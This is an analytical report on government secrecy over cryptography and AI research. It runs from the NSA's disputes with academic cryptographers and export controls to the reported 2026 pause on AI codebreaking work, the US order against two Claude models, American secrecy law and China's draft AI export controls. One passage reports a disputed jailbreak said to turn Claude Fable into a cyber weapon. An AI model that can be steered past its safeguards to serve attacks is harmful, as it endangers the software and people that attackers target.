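Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, tried to negotiate. He argued publicly that, with open research, foreign governments might adopt ciphers the agency could not break or learn how to attack American ones. In 1978 he suggested giving the NSA authority over cryptography similar to the government's authority over atomic energy research, which would have brought something like Restricted Data to a branch of mathematics. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund part of Adleman's research, which he had asked the National Science Foundation to support. Adleman refused because he feared the conditions, and the foundation paid for the work instead.

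A study group organized by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, considered compulsory review but in February 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask for changes but could not punish anyone who refused. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The NSA asked for few changes, many researchers never sent it anything, and the arrangement gradually lost whatever influence it had. In 1989 the agency objected to the publication of a paper on new ciphers by Merkle, then at Xerox. The programmer John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online.

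This was much like Gregory Breit's review of fission papers in 1940, except that Breit's physicists feared a German bomb and the cryptographers of 1981 faced no comparable enemy. The cryptographers also had growing numbers of commercial users, and colleagues in countries where the NSA had no authority. In 1987 the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity, which Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had invented and already presented at conferences. The government soon withdrew that order too.

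A war between the United States and China might restore some of the conditions of 1940. It would probably make American researchers more willing to submit papers, but it would have less influence on researchers in third countries.

### How long the secret leads lasted

The longest known lead concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed in the early 1970s and the US government adopted in 1977. The NSA advised IBM on the design and persuaded it that a 56-bit key was long enough. IBM kept its reasons for several design choices secret, and critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. Diffie and Hellman calculated that a machine costing about $20 million could try every key in about a day.

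DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, each of which combines part of the message with part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Mixing the same key bits into both messages of a pair leaves their difference unchanged, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. Only the tables disturb it, and if a table turns some differences into others more often than expected by chance, the attacker can use the pattern to work out key bits.

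Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published this technique in 1990. It easily broke several versions of FEAL, a cipher that a Japanese company had published in 1987, but DES was surprisingly resistant. Their best attack on the full cipher, published in 1992, required the target to encrypt about 140 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, so trying every key was still more practical. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known the technique by 1974 and had chosen DES's tables to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept quiet because the technique would work against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if IBM had disclosed it.

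| Discovery | Known in secret | Found in the open | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, published in 1976 | About six years |
| The RSA method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About three and a half years |
| Key exchange over an open line | Williamson, apparently in 1974, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, submitted in June 1976 | At most about two years |
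| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About sixteen years |

These cases give only a rough idea of how long secrecy lasts in mathematics. They include only leads that outsiders ended or that governments later admitted, and some that are still secret may be longer. But very few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s. With more researchers, differential cryptanalysis might well have become public sooner.

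The secret designers had a sixteen-year lead on differential cryptanalysis, but they were not ahead in everything. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published linear cryptanalysis, another general attack, which worked better against DES. IBM had not optimized the DES tables against it, which suggests that the designers did not know about it.

The secrecy did some harm in the United States. Because IBM could not explain its tables, American users spent years suspecting a backdoor in a design the government had helped strengthen. But they were right to worry about the key length. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

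### The export controls of the 1990s

By the early 1990s the government could no longer stop Americans from publishing cryptography, so it concentrated on restricting products. US rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies could generally export encryption only if its keys were short enough for the NSA to presumably break. The usual limit for mass-market software was 40 bits. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using computers at his institute.

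At home, the government tried a different approach with the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, as Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. The chip would have strongly encrypted people's communications, but government agencies would have held copies of the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the system, companies and researchers opposed it, and the administration eventually dropped it.

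The export controls lasted longer but did not stop encryption software from leaving the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which enthusiasts could legally take abroad and scan. A 1999 study led by George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. Also in 1999, an appeals court ruled that the rules violated a mathematician's freedom of speech. In January 2000 the government removed most of the limits on ordinary commercial products.

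The controls probably slowed the use of strong encryption for several years, especially in ordinary software, where people rarely changed the default settings. They also created a security weakness that lasted much longer. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick them into using one. A wartime limit on AI models might similarly leave weak versions in use long after officials lift it.

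### The announcements of November and December 2026

RSA and the Diffie–Hellman exchange would fail against a large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers. Cryptographers have therefore developed post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such machines. Several of the new US standards depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given point is easy on graph paper but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in that many dimensions. Some systems use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry makes keys smaller but might also help an attacker.

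On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an unreleased Claude model. They include a new attack, a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size *n*, but much more slowly than 2 to the power *n*. One example of a quasi-polynomial function is *n* to the power log *n*. When *n* is 1,024, this equals 2 to the power 100, which is tiny compared with 2 to the power 1,024 but still far too many steps for any real machine.

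This illustration shows how a major mathematical advance can leave working systems safe, though it is not an estimate for the attack itself. The new attack would need quantum computing on an astronomical scale to threaten today's systems, according to the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Goldwasser adds that the papers did not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers or weaken systems that use unstructured lattices.

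Two days later, on December 2, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The agency said that frontier AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use," but it named neither the companies nor the systems. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The advice was partly a reminder of existing policy. The agency already had a January 1 deadline for its new set of algorithms, as Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

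Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed their part in a joint statement on December 5. Researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. This suggests that they are in older public-key systems, but the companies did not name any.

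The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

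By December 5 the public record already showed that two leading companies had withheld mathematical results in peacetime after consulting intelligence officials. This resembled IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis more than the quarrels with professors. But IBM never told the public that it had found anything, while the AI companies announced that weaknesses exist. Other laboratories now know that a search is likely to succeed, which may encourage them to try, though they don't know where to look.

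### The reported pause and the proposed rules

The claim that the companies had stopped some research comes from unnamed sources and does not appear in the joint statement. The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI had paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography, and The New York Times reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request. Two longer reports followed on December 6.

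Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carried a Reuters story that cited two people familiar with the matter. They said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had come to a virtual standstill in November, and one of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. If that date is right, the lattice papers came out during the pause, perhaps because Anthropic had already finished the research.

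The same sources described rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit how far their customers could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI codebreaking research.

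Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do secret work under contract, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traced the affair to private conversations that began in the summer. According to the article, the companies told the government they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked for a pause, though it was unclear whether every company had complied. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime."

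The request is fairly well supported. Several outlets reported it, OpenAI did not deny it when Reuters asked, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke publicly in favor of the government's role. It is less clear how completely the companies stopped. In the joint statement, they still said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so the pause may not have covered all such tests. As of December 7, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed the proposed rules. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, noted that day that The Next Web had not independently verified the Reuters report.

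If the reports are accurate, an informal request achieved in weeks what years of negotiation with academics had not. One likely reason is that fewer people had to agree. In 1981 researchers could do useful work in cryptography with pencil and paper, so the NSA would have needed cooperation from hundreds of them. In 2026 only a few companies had models capable of these discoveries, and those companies also wanted good relations with a government that could delay their products.

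The pause also differs from most of the older cases in that the NSA reportedly asked companies in 2026 to stop the research itself. Szilard and Breit asked physicists to withhold papers while continuing their experiments, and IBM used differential cryptanalysis to strengthen its own cipher. A wartime government that wanted the results for itself would be more likely to have the research continue in secret than to stop it.

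### The arguments over the pause

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. This worry is reasonable because the findings could leak once they existed, and private companies were guarding them. The Soviet Union had stolen secrets from a far more heavily guarded project at Los Alamos.

But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, points out that the companies put far more effort into their models than into codebreaking, and that a thief who took the weights could do the research independently. Halting codebreaking research therefore protects little unless the companies also protect the models. The halt might even leave defenders worse off, because they would not know which systems were about to fail.

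Altman defended the government's involvement on a podcast released on December 6. In the longer passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he explained that designing stronger algorithms involves searching for attacks, which may also work on older algorithms still in use. He thought the government was right to decide how the work is done and "who sees what when." His support is somewhat more credible because his company would have to work under the restrictions, but the company could also gain if clearances kept smaller competitors out of the field.

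Critics doubt that any American rule can hold back the mathematics. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The history of public-key cryptography supports him over the long run. But the NSA may not need a lasting monopoly. A pause would succeed if it delayed foreign discoveries until banks, websites and governments had replaced the weak systems.

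However, the time available may be short. One Reuters source said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Mowshowitz expects a gap closer to twelve months in this field. The pause had used up about two thirds of the American lead if the gap was 90 days, or about a sixth if it was twelve months. Even the lower figure may overstate the loss, because the companies were still improving their general models and could probably make up some of the lost time quickly if they resumed. Stopping American work also would not necessarily delay a Chinese laboratory that was making its own discoveries.

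Replacing old cryptography will take longer than a few months in many places. The NSA warned that some devices have cryptography built into their hardware, which owners may be unable to update. A pause also only postpones the day when someone can read messages that an adversary has already recorded. That delay is valuable for a military order that will be out of date in a week, but much less so for the identity of a spy.

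Goldwasser accepts that researchers should sometimes delay disclosing a dangerous result while others repair the affected systems, but objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and a pause would keep some of the most capable attackers from trying. Goldwasser has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this is also the standard view among cryptographers. Castro likewise argues that restrictions would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

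Both would give the NSA notice of serious flaws, or at least welcome some coordination with it. It is harder to say whether researchers can rely on the agency to use early notice mainly for defense, because it also exploits weaknesses in other countries' systems. Its record is mixed. The NSA helped IBM strengthen the tables in DES but also favored the short key. Castro recalls that documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret efforts to undermine cryptography, including its influence over a US standard for generating keys, which the standards agency later withdrew.

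A clearance requirement would also divide the companies' staff. The companies employ foreign experts around the world and would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for Americans. One of the Reuters sources said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it. Restricted Data had created the same possibility in 1946, mostly in theory, but at an AI company with an international staff it could affect the people who made the discovery.

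## The US order against two Claude models, and American law on secrecy

The NSA's reported pause on codebreaking research depended on the companies' agreement, but earlier in 2026 the US government had used a legal order against one of them. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its two most powerful models. The order lasted less than three weeks and no court ruled on it, but it showed how quickly an administration can force a company to withdraw a model under existing law. Blocking the publication of papers would be legally much harder, even in a war.

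### The letter of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

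The two sides gave different reasons for the order. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account is relayed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company says this found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to determine which account is correct.

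Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the department's own regulations, lets it send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users in specified countries, but the order covered every foreigner. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this "without precedent."

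Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office released as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

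On June 26 the government let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. By July 1 it had lifted the order entirely, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, attributed the change to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Legion then dropped its suit, which Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers, links to the return of international access.

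### Whether a model's reply is an export

US export rules cover technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule fits model weights fairly well, because anyone who receives them can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights; they send a prompt to the company's servers and get an answer back.

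Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which its members evidently thought it lacked.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release." According to a 2016 rule, theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release, since the technology itself stays hidden. Commerce could answer that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic has often complained. The essay responds that the deemed export rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct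 the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a release.

The comparison is slightly imperfect because developers routinely use distillation to train models, while reconstructing source code is slow and inefficient. This difference gives Commerce a reasonable policy argument, but it doesn't change the wording of the rules.

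Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory. A particular answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use an item that was already controlled, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The government could then require a license only for dangerous answers. In June, Commerce instead restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that they would help to build.

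The critics probably have the better reading of the current rules. That might matter only briefly in a war, because Congress could pass the remote access bill and Commerce could try to rewrite its definition of a release.

### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. The order stated that it did not impose mandatory licensing. Officials showed the resulting framework to selected companies at the White House on August 4 but did not publish it, so the public knows about it only through people who attended or heard about the briefings.

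Under a framework described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a developer can give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. During that time the company keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release.

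The exclusion may not last; Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told the companies they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), pointed out that the best open models are largely Chinese, and a voluntary American review would not reach those. A war might change the government's view of American open-weight developers, who are much easier to reach.

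Secrecy also made the framework hard to follow. In September another Axios report, also titled *Scoop* (2026), found that companies briefed on the framework were essentially relying on memory. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished.

Conner had argued earlier, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), that after the order against Anthropic the reviews were voluntary in name only. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it held the broad launch until officials approved it in July. The threat of a similar order may well have influenced OpenAI, though it also had government contracts to protect. Either way, the administration delayed a major release without using any legal power.

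### What the law would allow in a war

A president could classify the government's own AI work immediately. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, also lets officials classify information that others produce for the government. A president can rewrite that order without Congress, but cannot use it to silence a company that has no government contract or clearance. The practical way to extend classification to such companies is therefore to offer them contracts. OpenAI already has a contract to provide AI on classified systems, and a wartime government could pay frontier companies to do their training research under similar rules.

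Restricted Data, the "born secret" category from 1946, already covers a small part of AI. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that an open-weight model could itself be Restricted Data if anyone could extract secret bomb designs from its weights. With a closed model, the company can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a violation before it happens. That power could block a particular release, but it doesn't extend to ordinary training methods.

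Imposing secrecy on training methods would require a new statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a usable precedent and argue that courts would expect Congress to authorize such a large new power explicitly. Congress would also have trouble defining what was secret. The Atomic Energy Act could refer to weapons and a few materials, but a method that makes a military model cheaper to train usually does the same for a chatbot. Congress would be left with either a narrow definition that misses most of the important research or a broad one that covers most of the field.

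The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the successor to the wartime law that Gross studied, still lets the government impose secrecy orders on patent applications. Orders normally last a year and are renewable, but in a war they last until a year after hostilities end. Inventors can claim compensation. The orders would not affect companies that keep their training methods as trade secrets, or researchers who post a paper and never apply for a patent.

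Export controls would also apply to companies that never file for patents. The Biden administration imposed controls on exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Even that rule exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. The export regulations exclude most published material. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research in science and engineering whose results the researchers intend to publish and share. A university group can therefore work with foreign students and post its results without a license.

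Commerce wrote those exclusions into its regulations and could narrow them, as it did in 2020 when it began requiring a license to post certain computer files online if a machine can use them to make gun parts. Weights resemble those files more than a paper does, because a user can load them directly into a machine. Commerce might also send a developer an "is informed" letter shortly before an open-weight release, while the weights are still private. Nobody has tested whether the developer could escape that order by publishing the weights.

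Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency can block dealings with foreign governments, companies and individuals. This power could end most joint projects with Chinese laboratories. But the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" such as books, films and, very likely, scientific papers. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. The exemption does not protect material under certain existing export controls or disclosures that violate the espionage laws. Legion argued in its suit that Fable's answers were also informational materials, but the case ended before a judge could decide.

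The government has the most freedom to restrict publication when it is paying for the work. It can require contractors to get approval before publishing, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review. Universities have had more protection. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a requirement that Stanford get approval before publishing preliminary results from government-funded research on an artificial heart. The Supreme Court also held in 2013 that the government cannot use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded program. A wartime agency could probably attach strict secrecy terms to new defense contracts, but it probably could not use a small grant to control everything a university department publishes.

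### Papers, code and weights under the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. In the leading case, from 1971, the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop The New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher take this as the standard that secrecy for AI research would have to meet. They think it would be hard to meet without strong evidence, since most of the feared harms have not happened.

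The government did once temporarily block publication, in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources, without access to secret documents. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. Judge Robert Warren reluctantly granted a preliminary injunction. About six months later a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful.

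This case supports secrecy in AI less than it may appear to. In 1979 the government could point to a weapon whose effects everyone knew and to a statute that covered it. A paper on cheaper training is several steps away from any particular harm, and a judge would have no statute to apply. An AI paper that explained how to make a model design a pathogen, for example, might come closer to the facts of the 1979 case.

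Computer code is harder to classify because it both expresses ideas and does things. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The government's export rules required a license. A district court held that source code is speech, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999, partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but did not extend this to object code. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again, so *Bernstein* is not binding. Later courts have often accepted restrictions aimed at what code does, even where they treated the code as partly speech.

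Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but probably not weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable code, discuss them and teach them. Weights resemble object code because they are billions of learned numbers that people don't use to communicate with each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, makes a similar argument. Papers are better protected than either because they are plainly speech, although Mark and Scher think courts may give somewhat less protection to commercial research.

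Others disagree about the weights. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are themselves "pure speech," so restrictions on them should face the strictest review. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes a judge who doubted that a language model's words are speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights are tools for expression and get some protection, but less than speech itself.

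The middle position seems the most likely to prevail. The same weights that produce text can also be used to find software flaws or design proteins, and a court could uphold a restriction aimed at those uses without deciding that the text is unprotected. A model's answers could still be protected because people have a right to read them.

If the First Amendment gives weights some protection, the government could still require a license to release them. According to Mark and Scher, courts have required licensing schemes that affect speech to provide clear standards, a prompt decision, and access to a judge, and to make the government justify any refusal. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. The June order would be a poor model for such a system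 because it had no published standard for getting it lifted.

### Whether courts would defer

Many people expect judges to defer to the government in a serious war. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5* (2026), predicts that officials would ensure sufficiently unacceptable rulings on AI were "worked around, overridden or ignored." Precedent gives this view some support. In 1931, the Supreme Court's main early decision against prior restraint made an exception for wartime facts such as the sailing dates of troopships. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let the government forbid training terrorist groups even in peaceful activities, without proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support limits on open-weight releases. In January 2025, the Court unanimously upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face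 a ban, giving considerable weight to the government's security concerns.

However, in both of those cases the government was enforcing an act of Congress. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, the Court ordered him to give them back. The Court also ruled against the government in wartime in the Pentagon Papers case. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory licensing system for AI models if it had no plausible basis in statute. A war would make judges more willing to believe official warnings, but they probably still wouldn't let a president create a born-secret category for AI without an act of Congress.

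Congress could remove that obstacle. In 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the Second World War, it authorized secrecy orders on patent applications. After a major attack, it would probably act within weeks. A statute limited to weights and a few dangerous techniques would have a fair chance of being upheld in court, but one covering most machine learning papers would not.

Court protection may also come too late to help. Anthropic complied with the June order instead of suing, and the one customer who sued never got a ruling. *Progressive* and *Bernstein* also ended without a final ruling on the constitutional question. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) avoided a constitutional challenge to the arms export rules by finding that the plaintiff did not need a license. A company that depends on government contracts, chips and goodwill has little reason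 to fight for years over one paper. Universities and open-weight developers would be more likely to sue, since publication is central to their work.

The table gives the likely position at the start of a war, before Congress had passed anything new.

| Power | What the executive could do at once | What would need Congress | What a court would probably stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Classify government AI work and offer companies secret contracts | Secrecy for research that a company does for itself | An order silencing a private laboratory with no contract or statute behind it |
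| Restricted Data | Sue to block a model that would disclose nuclear weapon designs | A similar category for AI methods | A ban on most machine learning papers, even with a new statute |
| Secrecy orders | Freeze AI patent applications until after the war | Orders against inventors who never file | Little, if officials keep to patent applications |
| Export controls | Require licenses for closed weights, chips and technical help to foreigners | Clear authority over remote use of a model | Licensing of ordinary scientific papers |
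| Emergency economic powers | Cut off dealings with Chinese companies and laboratories | Repeal of the exemption for informational materials | Use of these powers to block papers |
| Funding and contracts | Require review before publication in new defense contracts | Large new budgets for secret research | Conditions that restrict research the government does not fund |

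## China's draft export controls on AI technology

The Chinese government would face few of the legal obstacles that an American president would. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. The draft would still allow most open publication, including nearly all new open-weight releases, though some Chinese commentators called it an "AI ban." But it would also create a licensing procedure for the most capable models, and officials could use that procedure to stop releases in a war.

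### What the draft covers

The catalogue has one list of technologies that companies may not export and a much longer list of those they need a license to export. The draft would add 14 technologies to the banned list and 26 to the restricted list. Besides AI, the draft covers biomedicine and solar power.

The draft's banned AI exports would include tools that use AI to write and mutate malicious code, large models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive category in Chinese data law), and high-performance agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The restricted list includes AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities and models trained on "important data," a less sensitive category. It also includes the design of some advanced AI chips, according to Global Times' *China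 adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The restrictions also cover the most powerful general models. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, a Chinese magazine article, sets out the thresholds. A model would need a license if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same figure that the Biden administration used in its abandoned rule on closed weights.
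- It has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The draft also sets thresholds for AI agents. One condition is the ability to break a job into at least 20 linked steps, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps. Another is the ability to run 60 agents together on a task.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Rong expects little effect on DeepSeek's model or the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exclusion would not cover it.

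### A laboratory with new weights to release

If a Chinese laboratory trained a model with three trillion parameters, its obligations would depend on how foreigners got the model. The table shows what those obligations would be once the revised catalogue takes effect, based on the commerce ministry's answers to reporters in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026).

| How the model reaches foreigners | Proposed treatment |
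|---|---|
| They use it through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | No license needed |
| A small version runs on their own devices | No license needed |
| The laboratory publishes the weights | An automatic license |
| The laboratory runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Probably an automatic license |
| The laboratory installs it on a foreign customer's servers | An ordinary license |

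The draft would let foreigners use China's best models as a service but control the transfer of the technology behind them. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using Claude online but did not address open weights.

An automatic license is mostly a reporting requirement. The ministry says companies will essentially be able to report a release and export immediately. The same treatment would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources and to work on international standards.

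The two ministries' *Announcement No. 48* (2026), a temporary rule, already requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies. It also covers exports started but not finished by October 16. Companies must register when they transfer ownership abroad, license technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control, and the commerce ministry can require registration in other cases.

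Open release is not on that list by name, but an open-weight license lets anyone in the world use the model, so it plausibly counts as licensing technology for use abroad. Exporters must judge for themselves whether the duty applies. Within about a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained clearance for open releases and foreign licensing, according to *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) notes that The Next Web had not independently verified this. Cailian Press' *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration* (2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released. A laboratory planning a release this winter would be sensible to register too.

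### Where the text is unclear

On the registration form, companies state who will receive the technology, in which country, and for roughly how much money, but a public download has no particular recipient or price. The announcement doesn't describe an approval step or what would happen if officials objected to what a company had registered.

It is also unclear how the bans and the automatic licenses fit together. A lawyer who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies will not be able to export banned technology at all. Presumably, then, a laboratory could not publish the weights of a model trained on core data, even though open releases in general get automatic licenses. Developers train on so much text that some may find it hard to prove that none of it belongs to a sensitive category.

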